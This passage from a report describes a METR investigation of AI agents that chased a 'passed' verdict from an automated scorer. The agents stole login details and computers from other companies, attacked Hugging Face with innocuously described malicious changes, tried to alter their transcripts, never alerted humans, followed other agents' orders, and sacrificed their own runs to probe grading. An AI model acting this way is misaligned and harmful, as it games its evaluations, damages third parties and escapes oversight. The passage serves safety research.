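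The agents expected a check that OpenAI had never set up. Any of them could have earned full marks by submitting the answer it already had. As in the promise test, the agents were acting on a belief about the grader, and here that belief was false.

The agents' interest in the scorer also appears in their written reasoning. The investigators had AI systems label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and each agent could have more than one motive.

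| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the practice program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for around 60 of them, and solutions or records were the main motive for around 30. METR considers the line between these motives blurred, since an agent might want old records to see how the scorer had treated them.

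These numbers are less reliable than they look because the investigators didn't have time to check the labels carefully. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, which had supplied some of the attackers. They noticed that it often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They had no access to the research model, and their remit didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour or what happened after 13 July.

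The agents' conduct is better evidence than the labels. An agent that wanted only the correct answer could have stopped once it had the shortcut, and an agent that wanted to follow its instructions would have had no use for a faked success. These agents worked for several days to get a verdict of "passed", and they seized login details and computers belonging to other companies to get it. The desire for that verdict is the motivation in dispute, and it led them to act well beyond the machine that would record it.

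The agents were drawn to records and machinery more than to people. At least 20% of them showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, or around 50% by a looser count. About 7% of the transcripts contain a successful alteration, always a small trial. In these efforts, the agents reasoned about the automatic scorer. The investigators found very little reasoning about hiding from humans, although some agents gave harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious changes at Hugging Face. One agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, but it asked the other agents first and dropped the plan after one of them vetoed it as manipulation.

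Ethical doubts rarely held the agents back. They often acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but carried on. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. Even so, by 13 July the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer. Most of the leading agents stopped running early on 12 July, probably because something outside their control ended their runs.

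None of this shows whether the agents wanted to pass for its own sake. Their instructions gave them a task with a clear test of success, and training may have taught them to persist until they met it. The setting probably mattered too. The critic of the metagaming study, who uses GPT-5.6 Sol for programming nearly every day, says they have never seen it cheat and suspects that models pursue high scores mainly when a task resembles a graded exercise. Others say that models cheat fairly regularly in everyday coding, especially on long, unsupervised tasks. The critic doesn't deny that models adapt to their graders, so the disagreement is mostly about when they do it.

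### Agents that risked their own runs

Reports that some agents sacrificed themselves are broadly accurate. METR describes agents that volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own chances, and found several cases where a volunteer crashed, broke or ended its own run while supplying information to the others. One agent tried something that might have shut it down permanently. Its transcript ends right afterwards, and the other agents warned against repeating the attempt.

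An agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to end its run to help others. If it thought it had a 2% chance of passing, ending its run would lower its expected score by 0.02. Even if it thought it had no chance, it would be indifferent between helping and refusing. In the clearest cases, several agents arranged to send information that would arrive after they had submitted their answers and stopped running. Some noted in their reasoning that they would never see it.

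Many of the agents that made sacrifices gave up little, however. Organisers looked for volunteers that had little of their budget left, or that believed the scorer would reject them because they had already seen the shortcut's answer. They also applied pressure, telling one reluctant agent that it had nothing to lose and could save hundreds of others. It decided to go ahead, but the investigators couldn't confirm that it did. Another still had a very large budget and hesitated to give it up, then reasoned that its prospects might already be close to nothing. METR couldn't establish how that attempt ended.

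At least one agent put its own task first. It had invented a way of sending back information about the scorer after submission, and it prepared a more ambitious version for its own run. Shortly before submitting, it estimated that this experiment had more than a 10% chance of spoiling its result and could add little to what the group already knew, so it deleted it.

A system might behave as the volunteers did if it wants high scores for every run of the same model, not only for its own episode, or if it follows orders from whichever agent seems to be in charge. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain some of this behaviour. The agents rarely bargained over favours, and METR didn't notice any of them taking the group's help while leaving the work to others. This is hard to reconcile with Mallen's picture of reward-seekers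 that help one another only when it benefits them.

The volunteers also gave the group information about grading that no agent could have obtained alone, because an agent stops running when it submits its answer and so can't watch itself being graded. After many failures, one volunteer's run sent back part of the command that started the scorer, and later agents used it to target their own experiments more precisely.
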